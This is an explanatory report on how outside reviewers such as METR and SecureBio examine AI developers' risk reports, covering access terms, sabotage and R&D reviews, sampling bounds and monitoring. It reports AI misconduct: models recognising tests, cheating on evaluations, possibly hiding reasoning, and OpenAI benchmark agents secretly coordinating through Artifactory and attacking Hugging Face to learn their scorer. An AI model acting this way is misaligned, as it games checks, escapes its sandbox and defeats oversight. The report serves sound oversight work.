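# What outside reviewers of AI threat models are allowed to see and say

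## What outside reviewers do and what their terms settle

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies that build the most capable AI models write accounts of how those models might cause severe harm and why they consider the risk acceptable. Since 2023, a small number of outside organisations have examined parts of that reasoning. Some read the developer's documents, others test the models, and since late 2026 a few have worked inside the companies. These reviewers see most of what they see because the developer agreed to show it, and the terms of that agreement largely determine which mistakes they can find and how much of the result the public hears.

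### A risk claim, step by step

A threat model is an account of how an AI system could lead to serious harm, including who or what acts, by which steps, and what would have to be true for the harm to occur. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how large the risks from its AI models are. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power use a stricter form, the safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with each claim tied to its evidence and assumptions. A reviewer here is any person or body outside the developer that examines its risk reasoning, whether nonprofit, company or government institute.

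Suppose a risk report claims that a new model gives novices little help with a biological weapon. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses a similar claim as an example. The risk report's claim combines at least five steps, and outsiders can check some far more easily than others.

| Step in the argument | What a reader of the public report can check | What takes private evidence |
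|---|---|---|
| 1. Novices fail mainly at practical laboratory work, so help would matter most there | Most of it: biologists can argue the point from published research | Sensitive details that the developer left out |
| 2. The developer's test questions measure help with that work | Only the description of the test | The questions and the scoring rules |
| 3. The testers drew out the model's full ability | Whether the report describes a serious attempt | Transcripts, prompts and the version they tested |
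| 4. The score fell below the level that would signal danger | The comparison, if the report gives both numbers | Individual results, and how staff chose the level |
| 5. Filters on the released model stop most dangerous requests that remain | A little, by probing the public product | Filter design, error rates and logs |

A public reader can judge the account of what holds novices back and whether the conclusion would follow if every step were true. The reader mostly has to trust that the questions were good, that the testers tried hard enough and that the filters work. The testers' effort is easy to misjudge, because a model may score badly if it lacks the ability, refuses to answer or is poorly prompted, and the published number doesn't show which happened. The Frontier Model Forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common flaws in safety reasoning.

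Developers have a decent reason to withhold some of this material. A good set of questions about weapon-relevant laboratory work is hazardous in itself, and a full description of the filters would help people get around them. The obvious compromise is to show the material to a few outsiders under conditions, though those conditions are still open to dispute.

### Three different jobs

Reviewing the developer's written argument means following it from the evidence to the conclusion and looking for gaps. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is doing this with the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Even without access to the model, a reviewer can catch an unstated assumption or a conclusion that goes beyond the data. But documents describe how a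 system should work, so the report may still look sound even if the filter in the example fails under load or the test harness contained a bug.

Reviewers who run their own tests do not depend on the developer's test design. A biologist with a different set of questions could overturn the claim about novices without seeing the original ones. But the outcome depends on which version of the model the tester receives and whether the model behaves normally under test. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, evaluators at the company, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research all found it unusually good at recognising tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model openly showed this awareness about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says more broadly in NPR's *This is how evaluators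 test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to ensure that results are informative much beyond the specific settings of the test.

Embedded evaluation, in which reviewers work inside the company, lets them see what the developer actually does, which they can't learn from reading or testing alone. In the biological weapons example, an embedded reviewer could look at the filter logs or ask the staff who set the danger level whether they moved it after seeing the score. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that such reviewers can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

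Real engagements do not always fit one job, and their labels are a poor guide to how much access reviewers get. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of how fast Anthropic's development was accelerating, based on about 11 weeks of internal company data and on staff interviews. Yet according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described that work as separate from the company's embedded evaluators.

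### The industry's own typology

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessments by purpose instead, and names three functions.

In confirmation, a reviewer checks the developer's assessment. The reviewer may re-run the developer's tests (replication), examine whether they measure what they claim to measure (methodology review), or follow the whole argument from results to safety conclusion (holistic review). For the claim about novices, a reviewer examining the methodology would check whether the questions cover the practical obstacles to making a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology.

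Robustness means testing the same safety claim with methods the reviewer chooses. These include open-ended evaluations and adversarial testing, in which people try to break the safeguards as an attacker would. Supplementation means giving the developer expertise or extra help, as when a virologist writes the laboratory questions.

Supplementation may well improve a risk report, but it doesn't give the public an independent check, since the virologist would be a poor choice to confirm afterwards that the questions were sound. When a developer writes that it "worked with outside experts", readers need to know which role those experts played.

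The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, with robustness testing added as a model approaches or passes one. That seems sensible, although it relies on someone having correctly judged how close the model is to a threshold. The typology also comes from the firms under review. It describes practices that members use or have considered, and the Forum says it is not a standard and does not cover broader AI auditing. The Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. A little over a year later, two of the largest developers were promising outsiders roughly the same access as an employee.

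### What every arrangement has to settle

Whatever the job, reviewer and developer have to settle much the same questions, in a contract or by default.

The terms first settle whether the reviewer gets the public risk report, a version with passages removed, or the full text. The reviewer may see the raw evidence behind the report, meaning transcripts, logs, test results, code and training records before the developer selects or summarises them. Otherwise the reviewer works from summaries, or accepts an attestation, a formal statement by the developer that a fact is true. The parties also have to agree which models the reviewer may test. The version on public sale is trained to refuse many dangerous questions, so a reviewer who wants to know what the model could do without that training needs a safeguard-free version, with refusals and filters removed or switched off.

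A reviewer without access to staff and systems can only read an engineer's write-up of a test, and can't ask the engineer what happened. The time reviewers get also varies widely. NPR reports that SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for an Apollo team to spend four months inside OpenAI.

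Confidentiality terms set what the reviewer must keep secret, and publication terms set who decides what is published. Some developers hold an approval right, which lets them block a report entirely, while others can only require redactions of particular passages. The section headings of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include other matters that terms can cover, such as dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

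A generous term can achieve little if another is restrictive. A reviewer who reads everything but needs permission to publish may help the developer a great deal and the public hardly at all, while a reviewer who sees only a summary can tell the public little that is new, even with full freedom to publish. For that reason, Apollo Research treats its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Readers who know what a reviewer could not see can at least discount the conclusion accordingly.

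Developers give two reasons for withholding information. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The danger of misuse is a strong argument against publishing the material but a weaker one against showing it to a vetted reviewer with good security. Commercial secrecy is harder to settle because commercially sensitive facts can also be relevant to the risk. For example, how a developer trained a model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of whether the model learned to deceive.

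No common standard sets the terms of outside review. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is none for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Developers also choose their reviewers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He wants legal mandates to change that.

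### Who the reviewers are

The field is small, and the same few names recur:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a donation-funded nonprofit in Berkeley, measures what models can do on their own and reviews developers' risk reports.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, which is a model covertly working against its developers' intentions.
- SecureBio evaluates what models can do in biology.
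- Transluce, a nonprofit research group, examines how well tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what the task-setter wanted).
- Goodfire, a company, analyses the inner workings of models, including while they are in training.
- Redwood Research, a nonprofit, studies the risk that people lose control of AI systems.
- Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is to evaluate Anthropic's models and test their safeguards.
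- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's body for testing advanced models.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, is its American counterpart.

### From informal tests to public pledges

Early arrangements gave reviewers very little. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR, try several early versions. The team could not fine-tune them (train them further on its own examples), and it did not have the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. The team worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. Nobody formally expected the findings to inform the decision to release.

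Some people had evidently mistaken METR's involvement for oversight, and METR later corrected that impression. It said that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, that it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and that the exercises were informal pilots or research collaborations.

In October 2025 METR published a review of an Anthropic risk report that it had read unredacted. This appears to be the first outside review done with that access. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* later proposed a rule that every frontier developer have one or more qualified outsiders assess its testing and risk reports and publish their conclusions.

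The larger promises came on September 12, 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face that summer. In an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei called on every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The team would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

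On September 29, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document with four layers of oversight. The companies agreed to run internal controls, to have an internal team check those controls, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and to have an independent board committee oversee all three. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text specifies no common auditor or testing method.

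Under the auditor clause, an outside auditor assesses only whether controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended. The auditor could confirm that the filter in the biological weapons example runs as designed without ever asking whether novices are the right people to worry about or whether the test questions were any good. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers mentions publishing them.

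Anthropic gave METR employee-like access in October, and OpenAI signed narrower pilot agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November. OpenAI linked its pilots to the Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but argued that they do not provide the employee-level access Altman had promised. Amodei now wants embedded evaluators written into law, one of his five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

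## Reading the developer's risk report in full

Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR reviewed three of Anthropic's written risk arguments. Each time, Anthropic gave METR more than the public text, though the material differed somewhat between reviews. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers one section of a broader report from February 2026.

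| What METR received | Pilot, October 2025 | Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Automated R&D, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the risk report | Drafts with and without the planned redactions | Unredacted text, with five passages that the public version omits | The public section and a nonpublic supplement |
| Anthropic's internal review of the report | Draft by its Alignment Stress-Testing team | Draft by the same team | Yes |
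| Other internal material | Sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier ruling on its autonomy | None listed | Questions from a staff survey, summaries of follow-up conversations, some monitoring results |
| Answers to questions | A checklist of assumptions, then details on five topics, in writing and in calls | Answers to more than two dozen questions | Further correspondence, plus the answers from the Opus 4.6 review |
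| Private staff interviews | One employee | None reported | None reported |

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team looks for flaws in the company's safety arguments, so METR could compare its own objections with the team's.

### The pilot report on sabotage

Anthropic defined sabotage risk as the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developers' intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The pilot report traced nine pathways, such as planting hidden flaws in code or poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic made three claims that counted against all nine: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

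METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic had overstated its claim about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that a model with bad motives would have to plan its concealment without ever writing the plan down, which seemed beyond Opus 4. METR replied that a model may not need to plan to keep quiet about a bad goal, because training could teach it not to write such thoughts down. The model might also learn to recognise tests and behave well in them without writing this down, in which case Anthropic's behavioural tests would show less than Anthropic had assumed. METR still considered this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and experience with earlier models.

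Information that Anthropic had given METR privately strengthened the objection. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intent. This works only if training hasn't taught the model to keep the text looking innocent. In a checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that it had not penalised the model for writing about deception and similar misbehaviour. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR also interviewed one employee, who had not seen the company's checklist answers and whose account did not differ substantially from them.

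A reader with only the draft could hardly have found that mistake. Anthropic found it because an outsider asked a specific question about something the company thought it already knew.

Anthropic also argued that Opus 4 was similar enough to its predecessors for their record to be reassuring. It based this partly on an estimate of how much "effective compute" had grown between models, meaning the computation needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. The public report omits the estimate. METR saw it, agreed with the redaction, and counted it among the few redacted details that mattered to its assessment. At METR's suggestion, the published report mentions that Anthropic shared such an estimate. But METR could not verify it directly, so the public is relying on METR's judgement of a figure that Anthropic supplied.

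An earlier version of the review contained 6 significant and 17 minor objections, and the published version has 3 significant and 9 minor ones. METR calls an objection significant if it casts real doubt on a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion. Anthropic addressed some objections by changing the report and others by explaining itself to METR, and a few of the final objections were new. METR published only the final list, so readers can't tell what most of the dropped objections were.

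### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 review

In its risk report for Opus 4.6, Anthropic set out eight pathways and four general claims, and concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR agreed, and said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence from outside the report.

METR had two major disagreements with the argument. One concerned Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of whether the model had harmful aims of its own. METR accepted that the assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals, but it was unsure of the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. Many of the test scenarios were artificial, and the model may have recognised them as tests. METR also knew of mild misbehaviour that the assessment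 had missed, and worried that it could have missed worse. In METR's own tests of how long a task the model could complete, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, although METR had not used the same detection procedures for both.

The other disagreement was about how much Opus 4.6 could do on its own. Anthropic offered little evidence of an upper limit and relied mainly on a small survey of its employees. METR doubted that such a survey would reliably catch new and worrying abilities.

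Private information made METR more doubtful of one part of Anthropic's case and less concerned about another. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was so similar to Opus 4.5 in training and ability that dangerous goals were very unlikely to have appeared. After learning privately how scale and training had changed, and looking at its own test results, METR thought the changes were too large for the older model's good behaviour to give strong assurance about the newer one. A reader with only public information has no real way to judge how similar the models are. Anthropic had also used an AI model to scan its training tasks for ones that might reward power-seeking, and METR at first considered the account of this scan a significant gap. Anthropic then disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that staff had given those a basic check by hand, and METR downgraded the problem to a minor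 one.

SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better at this than earlier models. But Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

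Anthropic revised the risk report after reading METR's draft review, and METR published separate reviews of the original and revised versions. In its review of the revised version, METR dropped two significant and six minor objections. One of these was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as practically the only source of misaligned goals, when other stages of training could also produce them. METR also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that models trained by Anthropic's current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals, but it kept both of its major disagreements.

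METR (2026) recommends the earlier review to readers because it covers the report as METR first received it. That seems right, because if METR had issued only the later review, readers would have judged Anthropic's reasoning by a text that METR had helped to repair. The later review is still useful, since without it the public would have only the earlier review, with its criticisms of passages that Anthropic has since changed.

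### One staff survey, examined twice

The February 2026 report also considered whether Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. It treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields, and so judged the overall risk to be very low. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model to be informative, so the claim about entry-level researchers rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. According to the report, none of them believed the model met that threshold.

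Anthropic had already published a more complicated account of the survey in the model's system card, the document it releases with a model to describe its tests. Three of the 16 respondents had initially said that Opus 4.6 could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools around it, and two had thought this was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five, and METR wrote in its March review that all of them had changed their answers after the follow-up. For the May review, Anthropic gave METR the questions and more detail about these conversations, and disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. So 15 of the 16 had put the chance below 50%. METR had missed the non-answer in March because it did not yet have the underlying material.

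The wording of the questions mattered more than the miscount. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the odds were 45% and one who thought them close to zero would have ticked the same box, and no number of such answers can establish that a risk is very low. The survey's introduction also described it as a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and a table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this framing could nudge staff to understate the model's capabilities. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five in the follow-up conversations, but it had received only summaries of those conversations.

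METR could have raised its other objections without private access. It pointed out that AI could speed up research enormously without automating all of it, for instance if models ran every experiment while people chose the direction. It wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as the early warning sign for other fields. It also doubted that employees accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, partly because of its earlier trial measuring that effect on software developers.

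METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but called the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this". It relied on its own test results and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. METR says it would likely have disagreed if it had only had the report's evidence. This is reassuring about Opus 4.6, but reviewers can't rely on months of public use when they must reach a view before release or when only the company's staff can use the model.

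METR again wrote two versions, this time basing the second on changes it expected Anthropic to make. The second version dropped the objection to the miscount and a minor complaint that the report omitted the survey's word "modest" when describing the assumed improvements to the model's tools. The expected changes make the account of the survey accurate but leave four significant objections in place, including the one about the 50% box.

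### A test too large to repeat

OpenAI arranged outside review when it released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify. The main worry was that a malicious actor would retrain a model until it became dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned the model itself to be as harmful as it could make it, and checked whether the result reached the level its safety policy calls "High".

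OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major laboratories have the equipment and expertise to run such an experiment. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead of repeating the experiment. Over several weeks, it gave them records of the test runs and details of the fine-tuning, and collected their structured recommendations, some of which changed the final procedure. It recorded in the gpt-oss paper and system card which recommendations it adopted, and gave its reasons for declining the others.

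That was probably a better use of the outsiders' time than running a weak copy of the experiment. But it left them dependent on OpenAI's effort, which they could judge only from the records OpenAI shared. Like METR's paired reviews, the list of adopted and declined recommendations lets readers see disagreements that the final text would otherwise hide, although OpenAI, the developer, compiled this list itself.

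### Chemical and biological weapons

METR did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February report, saying that it lacks the relevant expertise. SecureBio reviewed the corresponding chapter of the August report in a pilot. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an assessment of a later Anthropic model posted on the forum LessWrong, cites SecureBio's work as a model for others. It says that for major releases, Anthropic should at least arrange for an assessor to have all the nonpublic data behind the company's conclusion, get answers to follow-up questions, and draw public conclusions about the risk.

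The LessWrong assessment is a fair example of what outsiders can do without such access. It agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to be able to replace the rare expertise needed for a novel weapon, but noted that this conclusion depended heavily on a handful of specialists, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. It also suspected that an automated test of designing RNA sequences had understated the model's ability. Human participants had two to three hours for the task, at a wage the assessment put at $150 to $250 an hour, while the model had a budget of one million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process), worth about $50. The assessment could not determine whether a larger budget would have raised the score, which an assessor with SecureBio's kind of access could at least have asked about.

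Even a reviewer with SecureBio's kind of access can miss that a filter isn't running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report's section on these weapons contains a serious admission, and the lapse lasted eleven months. Readers know of it because Anthropic reported it.

### Threat models the report leaves out

In all of these reviews, the developer wrote the argument first and the reviewer responded to it. That makes a missing threat model harder to notice than a bad inference. METR caught some omissions. Besides the point about partial automation, it noticed that the 2026 report omitted an important assumption listed in the 2025 sabotage report: that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's. METR asked Anthropic to restore the assumption, and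 repeated the request in its review of the revised text.

METR did not comment on another change between the two reports. The 2025 list of nine pathways included leaks by the model that sabotage its developer, and the 2026 list of eight does not. METR set out the shorter list and agreed that low risk on all eight pathways would indicate low sabotage risk overall. Anthropic may have had a good reason to drop the pathway. Still, METR had reviewed both lists, and a reviewer new to the subject would have had even less chance of noticing the omission. Comparing lists also can't reveal a pathway that nobody at the developer has thought of.

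Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that helps choose its board, could perhaps widen the scope of a review. It can request an external review of the risk report. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report, and he thinks it should at least do so next time.

METR distinguishes reviewing a case from building one. In the pilot, it explained, Anthropic laid out its own evidence and arguments, and METR criticised them. An outsider who builds a case assembles an independent argument about how dangerous or safe the AI systems are, possibly starting from different threat models. METR tried something closer to this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), making its own assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside AI companies, with Anthropic, Google,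 Meta and OpenAI taking part. An outsider who builds a case can start from dangers that the developer never wrote down, but still depends on the company for much of the evidence about what happens inside it.

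## Raw evidence and the developer's own account of it

A reviewer who reads an unredacted risk report still sees only the evidence that the developer chose to write about. This is why METR miscounted the answers in Anthropic's staff survey. Reviewers would prefer to have the underlying material, but for a modern AI system that can mean thousands of transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did during a task), too many for a small team to read.

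### A scale of evidence

| What the reviewer gets | What the reviewer can do with it | What it can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's summary | Check whether the conclusion follows from the stated facts | Anything the developer left out, misread or never looked for |
| An attestation | Hold the developer to a definite statement | Honest mistakes, and facts just outside the wording |
| Answers to a questionnaire | Choose the topics, and compare answers between companies or over time | Problems nobody thought to ask about |
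| Transcripts the developer selected | See what the model did in those cases | How common the behaviour is, and cases the developer's search missed |
| A random sample of transcripts | Estimate how common a behaviour is | Rare events, and patterns visible only across many transcripts |
| Full logs with search tools | Follow a chain of events and look for counterexamples | Events the system never recorded, altered records, and whatever the search misses |

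The order is only a rough guide to value. A precise attestation about training can be more useful than many transcripts, because no transcript shows what the developer rewarded the model for. But an attestation is only the developer's word, and financial auditors do not accept management's word alone. Transcripts can also mislead if the developer controls them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites earlier research showing that the party under audit can manipulate the evidence, and concludes that auditors should test the evidence itself.

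Having a random sample of transcripts instead of selected ones matters most when reviewers assess how often a model misbehaves, because only a random sample lets them estimate the rate.

### What a clean sample can establish

Suppose a reviewer draws n transcripts at random from a very large collection, reads them carefully and finds no misconduct. Let p be the true share of bad transcripts. Each draw has a probability of 1 − p of being clean, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the reviewer can rule out any value of p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The upper bound is therefore the value that solves

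(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, or about 1% with 300 clean transcripts.

An upper bound of 1% is not very reassuring if the behaviour is rare and severe. In a system that performs a million tasks, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 bad runs. If the behaviour occurred once in 1,000 runs, a sample of 300 would contain no instances of it about 74% of the time. The reviewer would need about 30,000 transcripts without the behaviour to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

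The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every bad case. If the reader catches only half, the bound doubles to about 6/n. This matters because AI models now do much of the reading.

The bound fails when the developer chooses the sample, because a sampled transcript's chance of being bad is then no longer p. If the developer removes every bad transcript first, the sample will be clean whether the true rate is 0.1% or 20%. The reviewer then learns nothing about the rate from it, and more transcripts chosen the same way don't help.

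Selection can cause this problem even when the developer is honest. Staff who search for particular keywords will miss runs in which the model used other words, and staff who pick typical runs will leave out the strange ones. If the developer hands over its worst cases instead, the behaviour will look more common than it is. To get a usable estimate of how common it is, the reviewer has to draw the random sample and have some way of knowing that the list it comes from is complete.

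### What OpenAI told METR about GPT-5

METR spent three weeks evaluating gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, before OpenAI released it in August 2025. METR considered three threat models about autonomy, asking whether gpt-5-thinking could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, mislead them about its abilities or sabotage their work, or copy itself and keep running outside human control. METR tentatively judged all three unlikely.

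Some of METR's evidence was raw. According to OpenAI, METR could see the model's reasoning in some assessments and ran an automated monitor, built on another OpenAI model, over 789 runs. The monitor found no clear evidence of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly on a test. If all 789 runs were clean, the 3/n rule would put the rate of sandbagging below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But that bound would apply to ordinary use only if METR had drawn the runs from ordinary use and the monitor never missed a case. The runs came from METR's own tests, and staff who read transcripts by hand found that the model sometimes reasoned about being tested and, in one run, correctly named the exact test.

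METR dealt with what it couldn't observe through an "assurance checklist". It wrote down the assumptions on which its conclusions depended and asked OpenAI about them. The published summary gives three assumptions, with examples of OpenAI's answers:

- **Training had not made the results misleading.** OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and that there had been no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought.
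- **A large jump in the ability to sandbag or sabotage research was not to be expected.** OpenAI stated that the measured capabilities fitted the growth in effective training compute, and that it had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume.
- **OpenAI's own evidence agreed with METR's results.** OpenAI stated that it knew of nothing that would directly contradict the core results, and of no prompting techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve performance.

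METR could not have settled these points by testing the model. An outsider with access to a model cannot tell from it how the developer trained it, and has no practical way to prove that the company holds no contrary evidence. In its November 2025 report on a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used a very similar list and wrote that it was assuming the statements were true and had not independently verified them.

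The exact wording of such answers matters. OpenAI's statement would still be true if a technique had improved the model's performance noticeably but not drastically, or if training pressure had been indirect. Later in 2025, Anthropic responded to a similar checklist, and its first answer about training pressure was mistaken.

The wording of OpenAI's assurance also changed between the two models. For GPT-5, according to the summary, OpenAI assured METR that it knew of no technique or tool that would drastically improve performance. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it assured METR that it had shared any such technique or tool, which leaves open whether any existed. One line in the later list still refers to GPT-5's reasoning, although the list is about the newer model. METR may just have copied the line by mistake, but readers can't tell from the summary whether OpenAI gave a new answer.

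Readers of the GPT-5 report never saw OpenAI's full answers. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, later wrote that the redactions covered further details and specific language from the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on August 1. He said that they did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that review by OpenAI was reasonable for a report that was not meant as a robust form of oversight. That describes the exercise fairly, but the value of an attestation depends on its wording, so redacting specific language from the checklist removed what a careful reader would most want to check.

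The checklist was still an improvement. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. Without the checklist, METR would have had to make most of the same assumptions, and OpenAI would have made no statements it could be held to if an assumption proved false.

### One questionnaire, four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 extended this approach to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed each company's AI agents during February and March, instead of waiting for the release of a particular model. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) reports that it advised METR on the structure of this pilot and its agreements with the companies.

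METR gave the companies a questionnaire, reviewed nonpublic information about how they used their agents, and tested their most capable internal models with access to the chain of thought. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which carries METR's announcement, METR then prepared a private report for each company. The companies could approve which nonpublic evidence METR made public.

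The combination was stronger than a questionnaire alone because METR could compare some answers with test results. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives an example. One question was whether the models depended on their written reasoning, since a monitor that reads the chain of thought is of little use if a model can do the hard thinking elsewhere. METR had information about the models' architecture (how their internal parts are arranged), which showed that they could not carry out long sequences of reasoning without writing them down. It also had results from four benchmarks on which models had to answer without reasoning first. Those results might have revealed an error in what the companies said about the architecture.

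Other parts of the evidence had no such check. METR relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible, which did not rule out accidents of the kind Anthropic had discovered in 2025. METR also studied incidents that the companies had reported to it privately, alongside public ones and cheating in its own tests. The private reports could show that a kind of misbehaviour existed, but they gave little evidence of how often it happened because the companies chose which incidents to report.

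METR told its donors that the depth of access had let it put a bound on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. The access was much better than in 2025. But any conclusion that depends on a company statement METR took on trust is no more certain than that statement.

A standard questionnaire also lets reviewers compare a developer's answers over time, a use that will probably grow. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied updated answers to key claims from the questionnaire (METR, 2026). A reviewer who has the earlier answers can ask why one has changed, which is hard to do when each risk report presents its evidence in a new form.

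### The Hugging Face investigation

The most detailed public record of outsiders working with raw evidence comes from the investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the attack and the conditions under which the three investigators studied it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined them as a contractor.

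OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness. The ExploitGym paper estimates that about 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, the system they downloaded software packages from. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently hoping to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked.

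On July 29, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI deployed them internally or only tested them?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were their key actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
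7. Did the benchmark contribute to the behaviour?

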